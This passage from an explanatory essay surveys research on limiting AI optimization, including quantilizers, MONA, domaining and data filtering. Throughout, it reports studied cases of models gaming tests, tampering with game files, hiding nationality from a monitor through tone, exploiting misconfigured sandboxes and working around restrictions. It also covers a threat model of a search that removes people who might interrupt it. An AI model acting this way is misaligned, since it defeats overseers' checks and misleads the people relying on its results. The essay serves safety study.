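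Gui and colleagues also tested 13 reward models on five public sets of tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the answers ranked in the top eighth were better than average. The six exceptions all involved writing programs. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, choosing between two programs gave the best results, and choosing among 32 lowered the share of correct programs by 6 percentage points. With Starling-7B, any selection did harm, and the best-scoring of 32 programs was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a program picked at random. Kwa and colleagues had found mostly light-tailed scores in a Starling model of the same size, so light tails evidently don't protect enough against this harm.

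The test covers only 32 options at a time, which is a serious limitation. A fault confined to the top-scoring millionth of options has almost no effect until the search examines around a million of them. Good results with 32 options are therefore very weak evidence about a search through a million.

#### How wide a search the feedback can support

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe, although simple or random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. This is about as direct as any mathematical support for narrowing so far, but the benefit depends heavily on how much the capabilities are limited.

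In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) offer a way to estimate it. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a much larger model as the judge, and had each one choose among up to 8,192 answers. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The highest of many draws from a normal distribution grows the same way as the number of draws increases, so in their account, using a reward model to choose among a language model's answers is much like picking the best of many random numbers using imperfect comparisons. The fit was very close, although a plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest reward model.

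In this theory, the useful width of a search depends on how much feedback the designers have given the AI about what they want. A search too narrow for that feedback wastes some of it, while one too wide adds little and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The gains from more feedback come slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons by only 40%.

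### Keeping the options and searching less hard

Designers can also leave the option space wide and stop the AI from always choosing the top-scoring option. Yudkowsky calls this mild optimization. The best-known version is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while working at MIRI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it crashes the market.

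A quantilizer starts from a base, a source of ordinary options such as the plans that experienced hospital managers tend to suggest. It ranks those plans by U, keeps the best-scoring fraction q (the top 1%, for example), and picks one of them at random, giving more common plans a higher chance.

This gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed. The quantilizer draws from a fraction q of the base, so it can make any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. If the managers' plans do an average amount of harm C, then

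expected harm ≤ C/q.

Suppose one in a million of the managers' plans would start a rumour of infection. A quantilizer with q = 1% will choose such a plan at most once in 10,000 times, even if it has the highest score.

A limit on effort can give the same guarantee. Suppose an AI draws 100 plans at random from the managers' suggestions and takes the best. No plan is then more than 100 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single random draw, the same bound as with q = 1%. The quantilizer gets slightly more for the same risk: in the bell-curve case with equal spreads, its choice has an average V of 1.88, compared with 1.77 for the best of 100. So the thousand-rota limit from an earlier section offers more protection than it seemed to, provided the AI draws the rotas at random from a safe source. If it instead searches for high-scoring rotas and stops after a thousand, the guarantee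 no longer holds. Domaining gives no such guarantee either, because the AI still searches as hard as it can within each field.

The guarantee depends on how rarely the base produces harmful plans. If one in fifty of the managers' plans would do serious harm, then with q = 1% the bound on the chance of harm is 200%, which rules nothing out. Difficult tasks also weaken the guarantee because they require a small q. If only one plan in a billion would solve the problem, q has to be around a billionth, and the AI may then be a billion times as likely as the managers to choose a harmful plan. The risk also compounds when a quantilizer chooses each step separately. With q = 10% at every step, a harmful sequence of five steps can become 100,000 times as likely as it is under the base.

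Khalaf and colleagues tested a softer rule for language models, which gives every answer some chance of being chosen and better-scoring answers a higher chance. In one artificial test, the reward model's scores were wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, the softer rule gave around 10% higher true quality than always taking the top-scoring answer. Their method needs true quality scores for a sample of answers to set how soft the rule should be, so it helps only where somebody can recognise a good answer.

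Gui and colleagues compared a softer rule of this kind with examining fewer answers. In the six combinations where the top of the ranking was bad, each method raised the share of correct programs by about 9 percentage points over always taking the highest-scoring of 32 answers. At this small scale, examining fewer answers worked about as well as choosing less strictly among the same answers.

A third approach changes the score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a penalty for answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. With the penalty, results kept improving as N grew, whereas results from ordinary best-of-N improved and then got worse. According to the paper, an earlier method that favoured familiar answers was so cautious that it also rejected better answers that were slightly unusual.

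According to Arbital, mild optimization should help even if it works only most of the time, but a strong search could also exploit any flaw in the definition of "mild". A quantilizer that picks randomly among plans is safe only if none of those plans is to build a second AI that doesn't pick randomly.

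## Experiments that change the options and keep the goal

The best-of-N experiments varied how many answers a system could choose from, but every option was still a piece of text. Other experiments have varied what a system can do, what it can see and how far ahead it is trained to optimize, while leaving its goal largely unchanged. Most of these measure reward hacking, which means scoring well on the objective in a way the designers did not want.

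### Chess, and other games with files attached

A conventional chess program can output only legal moves, so it can win only by playing better chess. In February 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues published *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, in which language models had the same goal but could also access the code behind the game. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and some of them, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, sometimes tampered with the game instead of outplaying their opponent.

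The contrast between the chess program and the reasoning models is vivid but weak as an experiment, because they differ in almost everything, not only in their options. The program's record is also clean by definition. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, call the chess setting a toy.

A better comparison would add options to a game and change nothing else. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, came close with 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. They kept each game's scoring and added a small file system, containing planted ways to cheat, that the player could browse and edit. They had 12 models play each game in runs of three, and counted a run as cheating if the model cheated at least once.

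| What the researchers planted | Share of runs in which models used it |
|---|---|
| A file containing the solution | 12.7% |
| A bug in the rules, visible in the game's source code | 34.8% |
| A file showing the opponent's private instructions | 17.5% |
| A file that could change what the opponent was told | 3.8% |

The average was 17.2%, with models ranging from 8.5% (GPT-5.4) to 28.5% (Grok 4.1 Fast). Three of these tricks would be impossible without the file system. The most popular trick, exploiting the bug, takes only an ordinary move that the faulty rules accept. A player needs the files only to learn that the bug exists, so this trick depended more on extra knowledge than on extra actions. A player without files could still stumble on it. Some of the models may have found it by accident too, since Roth and colleagues concede that a weak model could trigger a bug without meaning to.

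They also varied how hard the solution file was to find, from giving its location in the instructions to encrypting it and hiding it among decoys. Models cheated less when cheating was harder. Hiding an option therefore partly removes it, but this works less well on a more capable system.

The study's standard instructions were deliberately ambiguous. They told the model to follow the rules of the game but did not say whether it could read other files, so a model might reasonably have thought that it could. In a separate test with five models, explicitly forbidding hacking made it rarer but did not end it.

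### Taking access away from coding agents

Programmers check their work with tests, which are short programs that run a piece of software and compare its output with the right answer. A language model that writes code can make the tests pass by fixing the software or by cheating. To tell these apart, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests so that they contradicted the written description of the task. They told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by breaking its instructions.

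Zhong and colleagues' main set has 349 software-repair tasks, each in two versions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in the version where one expected answer was wrong, and 54% in the version where the tests contradicted each other. The researchers then changed what the models could see and do.

| Change | What it limits | Cheating | Performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can read the tests but not edit them | Actions | Falls, especially for models that mostly edited tests | About the same as with full access |
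| Models cannot see the tests | Actions and knowledge | Falls to near zero | Falls |
| Models have a simpler set of tools | Actions | Falls | Falls |
| Models get one attempt instead of several | Effort | Falls from 38% to 33% | Falls from 83% to 80% |

Making the tests read-only has little downside, but how much it helps depends on the model. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating on the contradictory tasks by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 spread their cheating across four methods, including writing code that detected a test and returned the expected answer. Three of those methods still work when the tests are read-only, so these models already had other ways to cheat.

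Hiding the tests works much better because a model cannot tailor its code to a test it has never seen. But it also removes information an honest programmer would use. The hospital would face the same trade-off if it withheld patients' complaints from its rota AI, because the AI could not use them to learn which shifts leave patients waiting in pain.

The largest improvement came from adding an option to stop and ask for human help. With it, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. A model told to keep trying at an impossible task has no good option unless it can stop and ask for help. This is the reverse of the earlier example, where removing the best safe option left a dangerous one with the highest score.

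Part of that improvement may come from the wording, because the models were also told when to use the exit. On a smaller set of programming puzzles, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% with the same options available, but a similar change on the software-repair tasks lowered it only from 66% to 54%.

#### Tasks with an honest solution

Impossible tasks show what a model does when it has no honest way to succeed, but most work can be done honestly. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, used tasks that a model could complete honestly, such as cleaning data, searching logs and making a program faster. The 13 models worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, set up much like those in public tests of AI agents. They used a shortcut in 6.5% of cases on average. After Thaman tightened the environment, this fell to 0.8%.

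The models completed 83.2% of the tasks before the change and 82.8% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. They could evidently do the work without the shortcuts. This is the best evidence so far that removing options can make a system safer with almost no drop in the number of tasks it completes.

Only part of the improvement came from narrowing, though. Thaman restricted which files the models could reach, protected the grading process, checked each step, and randomized intermediate results, all at once. Restricting file access removed 36.9% of the shortcuts when tested by itself, which would bring the rate from 6.5% to about 4.1%. In one case, o3 had found a file of precomputed answers and copied them. When it could no longer reach the file, it did the analysis properly. Protecting the grading process removed slightly more of the shortcuts, 41.5%, but that change combined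 stricter checks with limits on what the models could alter.

Thaman also made the tasks harder while leaving the same shortcuts open. The typical honest solution went from 12 steps to 23, and every model cheated more. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had not cheated on the standard tasks, reached 1.8% and 1.2%, though those rates reflect too few cases to say much about either model by itself.

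This is a problem for narrowing. The number of dangerous options did not change, but the honest ones required more effort, and that was enough to raise the rate. The harder tasks also had tighter limits on time and memory. A limit on effort could therefore encourage the behaviour it is supposed to prevent, although the experiment changed too many things at once to isolate this effect. If the hospital restricted its AI so heavily that no honest rota could reduce the wait, it should expect the AI to choose from the dishonest rotas that remained.

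Roth and colleagues also found more cheating on harder puzzles, whereas Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. The results may be compatible. A harder puzzle takes more work to solve honestly, but an impossible task has no honest solution, and a more complicated program is harder to understand well enough to cheat on.

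#### Finding the gaps with another AI

Developers already narrow their systems' options during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes tasks in which the model had to repair faults in well-known software. The model sometimes went online for the official fix or a later version of the program instead of working out the repair from the description of the fault. The developers cut off network access to prevent this. They then had a second AI agent look for remaining leaks in each training environment, closed the ones it found, and ran the agent again.

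The second agent finds some of the dangerous options that developers would otherwise have to foresee, but a more capable model trained in the same environment might find options it missed.

### Shortening the horizon

In reinforcement learning, an AI tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. Training usually also credits an action for rewards that come later. This teaches the AI to plan, but it can also teach the AI to use its first step to set up an easy reward for its second.

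Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to remove this incentive. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training rewards each step only for itself, but the reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. If r is the reward for a step, the two methods choose the action at step 1 to maximize

ordinary training: r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + r<sub>3</sub> + …

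MONA: r<sub>1</sub> + the overseer's approval of step 1.

The AI can take the same actions under either method, but MONA narrows the set of multi-step plans that training can discover, so it belongs with the limits on effort. The comparison is also unusually clean, because in each experiment both methods received the same feedback and differed only in how far ahead they optimized.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which the researchers graded with the model's own tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very easy tests, so its programs scored high on them but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs. The researchers ran each method ten times.

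In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version whether to grant the loan. The researchers had designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Another model penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. When two applications differed only in nationality, it described the Welsh applicant's finances favourably and the English applicant's doubtfully. It then scored higher than was possible without using nationality. With MONA, its score reached that limit but did not exceed it, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

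The monitor had caught almost nothing in either case, so MONA prevented the trick without anybody having to detect it.

The third experiment varied the horizon gradually. On a small grid, an AI had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera, which ended the game once a box went in. The AI could cheat by blocking the camera with one box and collecting the reward more than once. When it optimized only one step ahead, it did the job as intended. As the horizon lengthened, it became more likely to block the camera. But when the overseer's approval was less accurate, the AI needed a longer horizon to do the job at all.

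#### What the shorter horizon leaves open

MONA does not prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written a program that contained the expected answers. In the hospital, spreading a rumour that empties the waiting room by evening might count as one step, and only the overseer's disapproval would prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge, so the method is again limited by what people can check.

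The overseer must also judge a step by how sensible it looks, not by what happens next. When the researchers based approval in the loan experiment on how a second, fixed model later decided the case, the smuggling came back. This rules out the most obvious way to make approval more accurate, which is to base it on outcomes.

MONA may also keep an AI from learning good strategies that its overseers don't recognize. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, partly through a move that experts first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues think an AI trained with MONA would probably never have learned that move, because no human overseer would have approved of it. They recommended against using MONA on the systems of the time and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

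A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), suggests that the drawback could be larger. It uses the same grid with the camera but replaces the perfect overseer with one that learned to judge from examples.

| Training method | Cheated | Did the job as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

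The first two rows come from data released with the original study. The last row looks safe mainly because the AI hardly ever accomplished anything. Heath says this too, and adds that the learned overseer may have been too poor to teach the AI much, good or bad. The new runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most were not repeated. Longer training might bring back the useful behaviour, the cheating, or both.

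### Finer control, better information and more thought

The idea that reward hacking depends on how much an AI can search goes back at least to Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They define an AI's optimization power as the effective search space of strategies open to it, which depends on the size of its neural network, the length of its training, the precision of its actions and the quality of its information. They built four simulations, covering road traffic, a response to COVID, blood sugar control and an Atari game, and wrote nine flawed objectives for them. They paired each objective, U, with a true score that stood in for V.

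In one traffic simulation, the AI controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones learned to stop their cars on the slip road, which kept the other traffic moving quickly but left the stopped cars stranded. With five of the nine objectives, larger networks did worse at what the designers actually wanted, and with four of those five, performance dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

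The test closest to narrowing the search varied the precision of the cars' controls. Pan and colleagues rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed amount, so a larger amount left fewer possible actions. As control became finer, U stayed about the same but the true score fell, so coarser control would have served people better.

This doesn't quite match the account of unforeseen maxima, because the AI got the same U in a worse way. It looks more like a case of Russell's neglected variables. It is also a single result, from one kind of simulation and one network size.

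Better information had a similar but smaller effect. In the COVID simulation, an AI set the social distancing rules, and its objective ignored their political cost. When more testing gave it better information about the epidemic, U hardly changed and the true score fell slightly.

Later work has moved from small simulated agents to language models, and its findings on effort are less consistent. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models eight tasks that they could game, five of which had nothing to do with programming. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording sales that didn't count. All the models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed the tasks more often at high effort. In three of the six cases, however, the difference could be due to chance, and every model gamed at least one task less often when it reasoned more. Two Claude models gamed the tasks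 at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it.

So limiting thinking time is a poor safeguard for these models, because more thinking gives them more chances to find a trick but also to notice that they shouldn't use it.

#### The same options, a different model

The newer studies also compare models that face identical options. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a design and initial training. DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero mainly by reinforcement learning, and V3 mainly on examples of good answers. In Thaman's tasks, V3 took shortcuts 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and found that gaming rose by between 32% and 170%.

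These comparisons can't prove that reinforcement learning is the cause, because the models in a pair may differ in other ways. Still, the two DeepSeek models' rates differ more than twentyfold, while restricting file access cut the average rate by little more than a third. This favours Christiano's view that designers should build an AI that wouldn't choose the bad option, rather than hide the option from it. Narrowing still has some use, because even the models that took the fewest shortcuts took some once the work became hard enough.

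### Narrow searches that found loopholes anyway

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, writes programs that construct or search for mathematical objects. A language model varies the best programs so far, a scoring program evaluates the results, and the cycle repeats. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports using the system on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answers in most cases and improved on them in several.

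The search also exploited flaws in the scoring, which the mathematicians call a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems require a condition to hold everywhere, such as a curve never dipping below zero, but a computer may check it only at a finite number of points. The search could then find a solution that met the condition at those points but broke it in between. In other cases it exploited unreliable answers from a cheap language model in the set-up.

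This is about as close as any current system comes to domaining. The search stays inside mathematics and outputs only programs. Keeping the AI away from psychology or computer security would not have prevented any of these loopholes, because finding them took only mathematics and knowledge of how the scoring worked. In this respect they resemble the tricks English hospitals used to meet the four-hour target.

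The narrowness did help afterwards, because a false solution to a mathematical problem harms nobody, and an expert can examine it, see why it fails and repair the scoring. In one case, giving AlphaEvolve less information also improved the results. When the mathematicians wanted a program that worked for problems of every size, they showed AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small problems, and it produced more general ideas.

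Much smaller option spaces have also contained surprises. Pan and colleagues found that some of their agents in the Atari game, which had only 18 actions to choose from, exploited a bug that froze their plane at the start of a level while the clock ran on. The objective rewarded staying alive without shooting, so a frozen plane scored very well. Zhong and colleagues describe a 1998 program that evolved ways to land a simulated aircraft and ended up applying a force so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score. In both cases the designers could have listed every control the system had, but not everything those controls would do in faulty software.

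At the extreme, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and told a model that the grader would give the most points for a particular wrong answer. This produced some of the highest rates of gaming in the study. The option was not unforeseen, since the researchers had put it there. The result therefore concerns the models' willingness to take a bad option more than their ability to find one.

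Outside these tests, designers may be wrong about which options an AI has. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company searched records of its recent internal tests for signs that its models had escaped their sandboxes. The search found no model that had broken through a sandbox to reach something outside, but it did find models that had made use of sandboxes staff had set up wrongly. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that most of the unintended actions its Claude models took during tests and internal work involved working around a restriction instead of stopping.

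### Misbehaviour that nobody thought to count

Options that nobody foresaw are hard to count in an experiment. Roth and colleagues recorded only the tricks they had planted, so a model that cheated in another way would have been counted as honest. Thaman looked for six broad types of shortcut in records of everything the models did. This method is more open-ended, but Thaman still describes the published rates as lower bounds.

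Thaman checked 50 of the runs that the automatic system had passed as clean and found no missed shortcuts. This is only partly reassuring, because the sample is small. If 6% of such runs contained a shortcut, a sample of 50 would still include none about one time in twenty. The measured rate in the tightened environment was 0.8%, so unnoticed shortcuts could outnumber the recorded ones. A person reading the runs might also overlook an unexpected kind of shortcut.

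Before-and-after comparisons have a related problem. When researchers remove a file of answers, they remove both the shortcut and the thing they were measuring, so the count has to fall, even if some models have switched to a trick outside the six types. The steady success rate makes such a switch less likely but doesn't rule it out. Thaman expects tightening to bring diminishing returns as models get better at finding subtler exploits.

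Other designs measure results instead of methods. The traffic simulation had a true score as well as a flawed one, and the programming experiment in *MONA* had a separate set of good tests, so a trick would show up as a gap between the two measures even if nobody knew how the trick worked. This requires a second measure close to V. Researchers can write one for a simulated motorway, but if the hospital had one for good care, it could have made that the objective.

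*ImpossibleBench* gets around this by using tasks that can't be completed honestly, so any success is evidence of a trick. The researchers did not have to imagine the tricks in advance, and some of those they caught were elaborate. The hospital could do the same by giving its AI a simulated winter with too few nurses and a target that no honest rota could meet. If the AI met the target anyway, the managers would know that it had found something they hadn't thought of. They would learn nothing about tricks that depend on things the simulation left out, such as patients getting tired of the brusque doctor and going home.

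## Whether a capable reasoner stays inside its domain

Most of those experiments narrowed the search from outside, by removing a file, a tool or a reward for planning ahead. Domaining has to work inside the AI's own reasoning. The hospital's AI needs what it knows about worried parents to write its leaflets, so something must keep that knowledge out of its search for rotas.

### Why designers can't switch off one subject

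Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI*, on Arbital, describes two obstacles. First, an AGI would think about cars and planes with the same general machinery rather than a hand-built module for each, so its designers could not weaken one ability and leave the other at full strength. Second, designers would have to understand that machinery well to know which abilities can be separated cleanly. For example, an AI that simply picks the option with the highest expected score has no "drive" or emotion to leave out, though people often suggest making an AI unambitious that way.

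The other obstacle is that more ability helps with almost any goal. More computing time, more data and a better understanding of the staff would all lead to better rotas. An AI trying to improve its rotas may therefore find that widening its own search helps, and its designers would have to prevent this everywhere it could arise.

One possible way round the lack of modules is to separate the ability to learn from the knowledge that learning produces, as Drexler proposes in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015). Babies, for example, can learn any language before they know any words. In Drexler's proposal, a powerful AI would write the smallest program that can still learn well. The program would leave out most facts because they take up space. Designers would then teach each copy only what its job required, and could restart it from a saved state after each task so that it didn't accumulate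 what it learned on the job.

This would work well for facts that nobody can deduce. A learner that has never encountered a human language can't work out the vocabulary of one, however clever it is, because it can't tell whether to guess Chinese, English or Klingon. According to Drexler, most of the content of fields like biology also depends on historical accident. But he concedes that once an AI has samples of everyday information about the world, it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much more it can infer. The companies that build today's leading models have done nearly the opposite of what he proposed, by first training them on an enormous range of human writing.

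An AI given a narrow task may still learn about much more than that task. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* argues that networks trained for a single job seem to develop the same general picture of the world as networks trained to predict everything. On this view, a very large model that learned to recognise handwriting from enough handwritten treatises could also hold a philosophical conversation. This is a thought experiment, but it suggests that designers should worry more about the training documents than the task, since a hospital rota AI trained on staff emails would learn about the staff.

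### When a search plans its own search

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a related hope, that a very capable AI could be a tool rather than an agent. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had compared such a tool to Google Maps, which works out a good route, displays it and leaves the driving to the user.

Bostrom replied that a powerful enough search could cause trouble even if it only reported its results. It might return a solution radically unlike anything the user intended, and a user who didn't see the problem might carry it out. The search could also cause trouble while still running. A sophisticated search might begin by planning where to look, what data to gather and how to use its computing time. The best plan might start with getting more computers and removing anyone likely to interrupt the search.

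Bostrom thought the programs of 2014 were far too weak to conceive such a plan, because doing so would probably require an understanding of the world at least as rich as a normal adult's. A defender of narrowing could take this as support, since an AI that knows only about beds and nurses can't plan around the people who might switch it off. Bostrom instead concluded that if agent-like behaviour might emerge unplanned from a powerful tool, it may be better to build an agent on purpose, with its goals in a known place where people can inspect them.

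Part of the danger depends on what the AI searches for. An AI searching for the best message to send its user has a reason to make its plan sound attractive, because the score depends on what the user does next, whereas an AI searching for the plan with the best results has no such reason. The hospital's AI should therefore search for good rotas, and never for reports that will get a rota approved.

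### An AI that does not model minds

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* is the most developed proposal for keeping a capable AI away from a subject, in this case minds. It describes an AI that carries out orders and is allowed to understand matter and technology as deeply as it can, but can represent minds only with models from an approved list. The name refers to the behaviourists, psychologists who avoided theories about what happens in people's minds. In the hospital, such an AI might know how many patients leave after three hours without a theory of why.

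Yudkowsky hopes that this one limit would ease several problems. An AI with no detailed model of its programmers would find it hard to deceive or manipulate them. It would not simulate people in enough detail to make the simulations conscious and able to suffer, a danger he calls mindcrime. It would not imagine hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. It would also find self-improvement somewhat harder, because that too requires understanding a mind. The entry calls this one of the few known restrictions that might make an AI safer to build while leaving it able to do something momentous, though its builders would still have to solve most of the other safety problems.

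#### How designers might build it

The entry outlines two designs. The first is an AI that may be able to rewrite itself, and that detects when a question is becoming one about minds and switches to the approved models. The second cannot improve itself, runs on algorithms its designers understand, and by design has little ability to model people.

Either design needs what Yudkowsky calls an epistemic exclusion, a rule that keeps some part of reality out of an AI's model of the world or admits it only in simplified form. Excluding aliens should be fairly easy because nobody has seen any, so the rest of the model doesn't need them. People are much harder to exclude because they affect nearly everything an AI observes. Arrival times, drug orders and the state of the waiting room at midnight all depend partly on what people think and feel. An AI that tries to predict these things accurately therefore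 has a reason to reinvent psychology, even if it doesn't label it as such.

So the AI would need to reliably recognise when it was modelling a person, even when it was ostensibly modelling something else. The exclusion would also have to survive any changes the AI made to itself, because an AI that noticed the exclusion was making its predictions worse might remove it.

In the simpler design, human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI thought about it. This might be mostly enough to keep the AI inside its domain if nothing got past them, but the AI might ask to model people in some new way once a second. If each request took a minute to check, the hospital would need 60 people checking at all times.

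The limit would also make it harder to give an AI a better objective. Many ideas for doing so involve having the AI learn what people want, and an AI that can't model minds can't learn much about that.

#### Checking the work of an AI that knows its examiners

*Behaviorist genie* is mainly about AIs that might turn on their makers. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a reason to avoid modelling people that also applies to better-behaved systems. In its example, a city asks an AI to design its public transport, first testing it on invented data. The AI produces sensible-looking designs with arguments in their favour. A design that looks good is probably good if the AI doesn't model people, but an AI that does may have learned what convinces the people who check its work. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such an AI to a student who has studied past exam papers instead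 of the subject.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose one transport design in five is good, and good designs always look good to the examiners. If one bad design in a hundred looks good by accident, an approved design has a 96% chance of being good. If the AI's knowledge of its examiners makes half the bad designs look good, that chance falls to 33%, even though the AI designs transport as well as before.

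Kumar and Garrabrant admit that the check would not be fully independent even if the AI knew nothing about people. Developers reject the designs that look wrong, repair the AI and try again, so over many rounds they may end up with a version whose faults they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this process to create less pressure toward hidden faults than an AI that models its examiners directly would.

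A system can also fool a check without knowing anything about minds. In a comment on Yudkowsky (2016), *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Christiano repeats a story he heard from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. A robot that was supposed to put a block in a slot instead held it far from the slot, in a position where it appeared in the camera images to be inside. Christiano thought the researchers had fixed the problem by adding data on the positions of the robot's joints. The trick required only geometry, so a limit on modelling minds would not have prevented it. Such a limit might help with an AI that aims only to get its reward button pressed, since in Yudkowsky's example that AI studies the person who presses it.

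*Thoughts on Human Models* also argues that ordinary programming mistakes would be less dangerous in an AI that knew little about people. If someone accidentally reversed the objective of a puzzle-solving AI, it would try to do badly at puzzles, but the same mistake in an AI whose objective was a detailed model of human wishes would make it try to bring about what people most wanted to avoid.

The two authors acknowledge that some tasks can hardly be described without describing people. A transport system, for example, exists for its passengers. Even abstract puzzles reveal a little about whoever designed them. The authors suggest that developers decide early whether a system should model people at all, since one that does should do it very well. They also suggest training AIs in computer-generated worlds, where the AIs would be less likely to develop models of people than if they learned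 from human text and video.

#### STEM AI

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a similar idea, called STEM AI, in a survey of 11 proposals for building advanced AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't reasoning about anything else. He thought such a model could still be very valuable, because problems such as protein folding can be solved without understanding people.

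Hubinger expected that the best possible solver of STEM problems would probably have aims that conflicted with people's, so a STEM AI's safety relies on the model never reasoning about anything outside its field. Even that isn't quite enough, because a model that reasons only about engineering could build another model that reasons about other things. Because the safety comes from not modelling people, a STEM AI also couldn't help researchers work out how to make later AIs serve people.

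### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano left a sceptical comment on *Behaviorist genie*. He could imagine the idea becoming relevant one day, but thought this too unlikely to be worth his time while more urgent problems remained. He would be shocked if developers accepted such a large loss of usefulness for safety. For that to happen, they would probably have to be extremely well coordinated, and every reasonable way of controlling AI would have to have failed.

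He also doubted that the limit would make the problem much easier. He found it hard to picture an AI that people could more or less control until it started thinking about them. He said that if merely thinking about people caused trouble, that would be a "super scary bug", a sign of something deeply wrong that would probably do harm in some other way. He assumed MIRI would agree.

Yudkowsky's omnipotence test gives Christiano some support, since an AI that is safe only while it knows no psychology would fail that test. But the objection has less force against Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about checking. Even a mediocre AI with no ill will can learn which designs get approved, which could make its examiners' approval less meaningful.

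His point about usefulness depends on how large the forbidden subject is. Nearly all writing is by people and about people, so removing everything that reveals human minds from an AI's training data would leave very little. Removing a few topics in biology is much easier, and researchers have tried it.

### Taking a subject out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text with material related to biological weapons removed. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a technical list. In the strictest version, the team removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the main training set. In a milder version, a second program classified the flagged documents from the last stage of training, and the team kept those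 classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

They tested the models on public multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the team set aside questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

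The filtered models were slow to relearn the subject. They were still resistant to relearning after 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text they had missed, whereas other safeguards for models that anyone can download usually fail within a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text.

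The protection disappeared when the information was supplied with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models answered these well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

These results are good evidence that developers can keep facts out of a model, but much weaker evidence that they can stop a capable reasoner from working those facts out. The models were small and answered single questions. The team stopped training its ordinary model once it reached 50% on the public test, and a model that can barely recall a subject is unlikely to reconstruct it from first principles.

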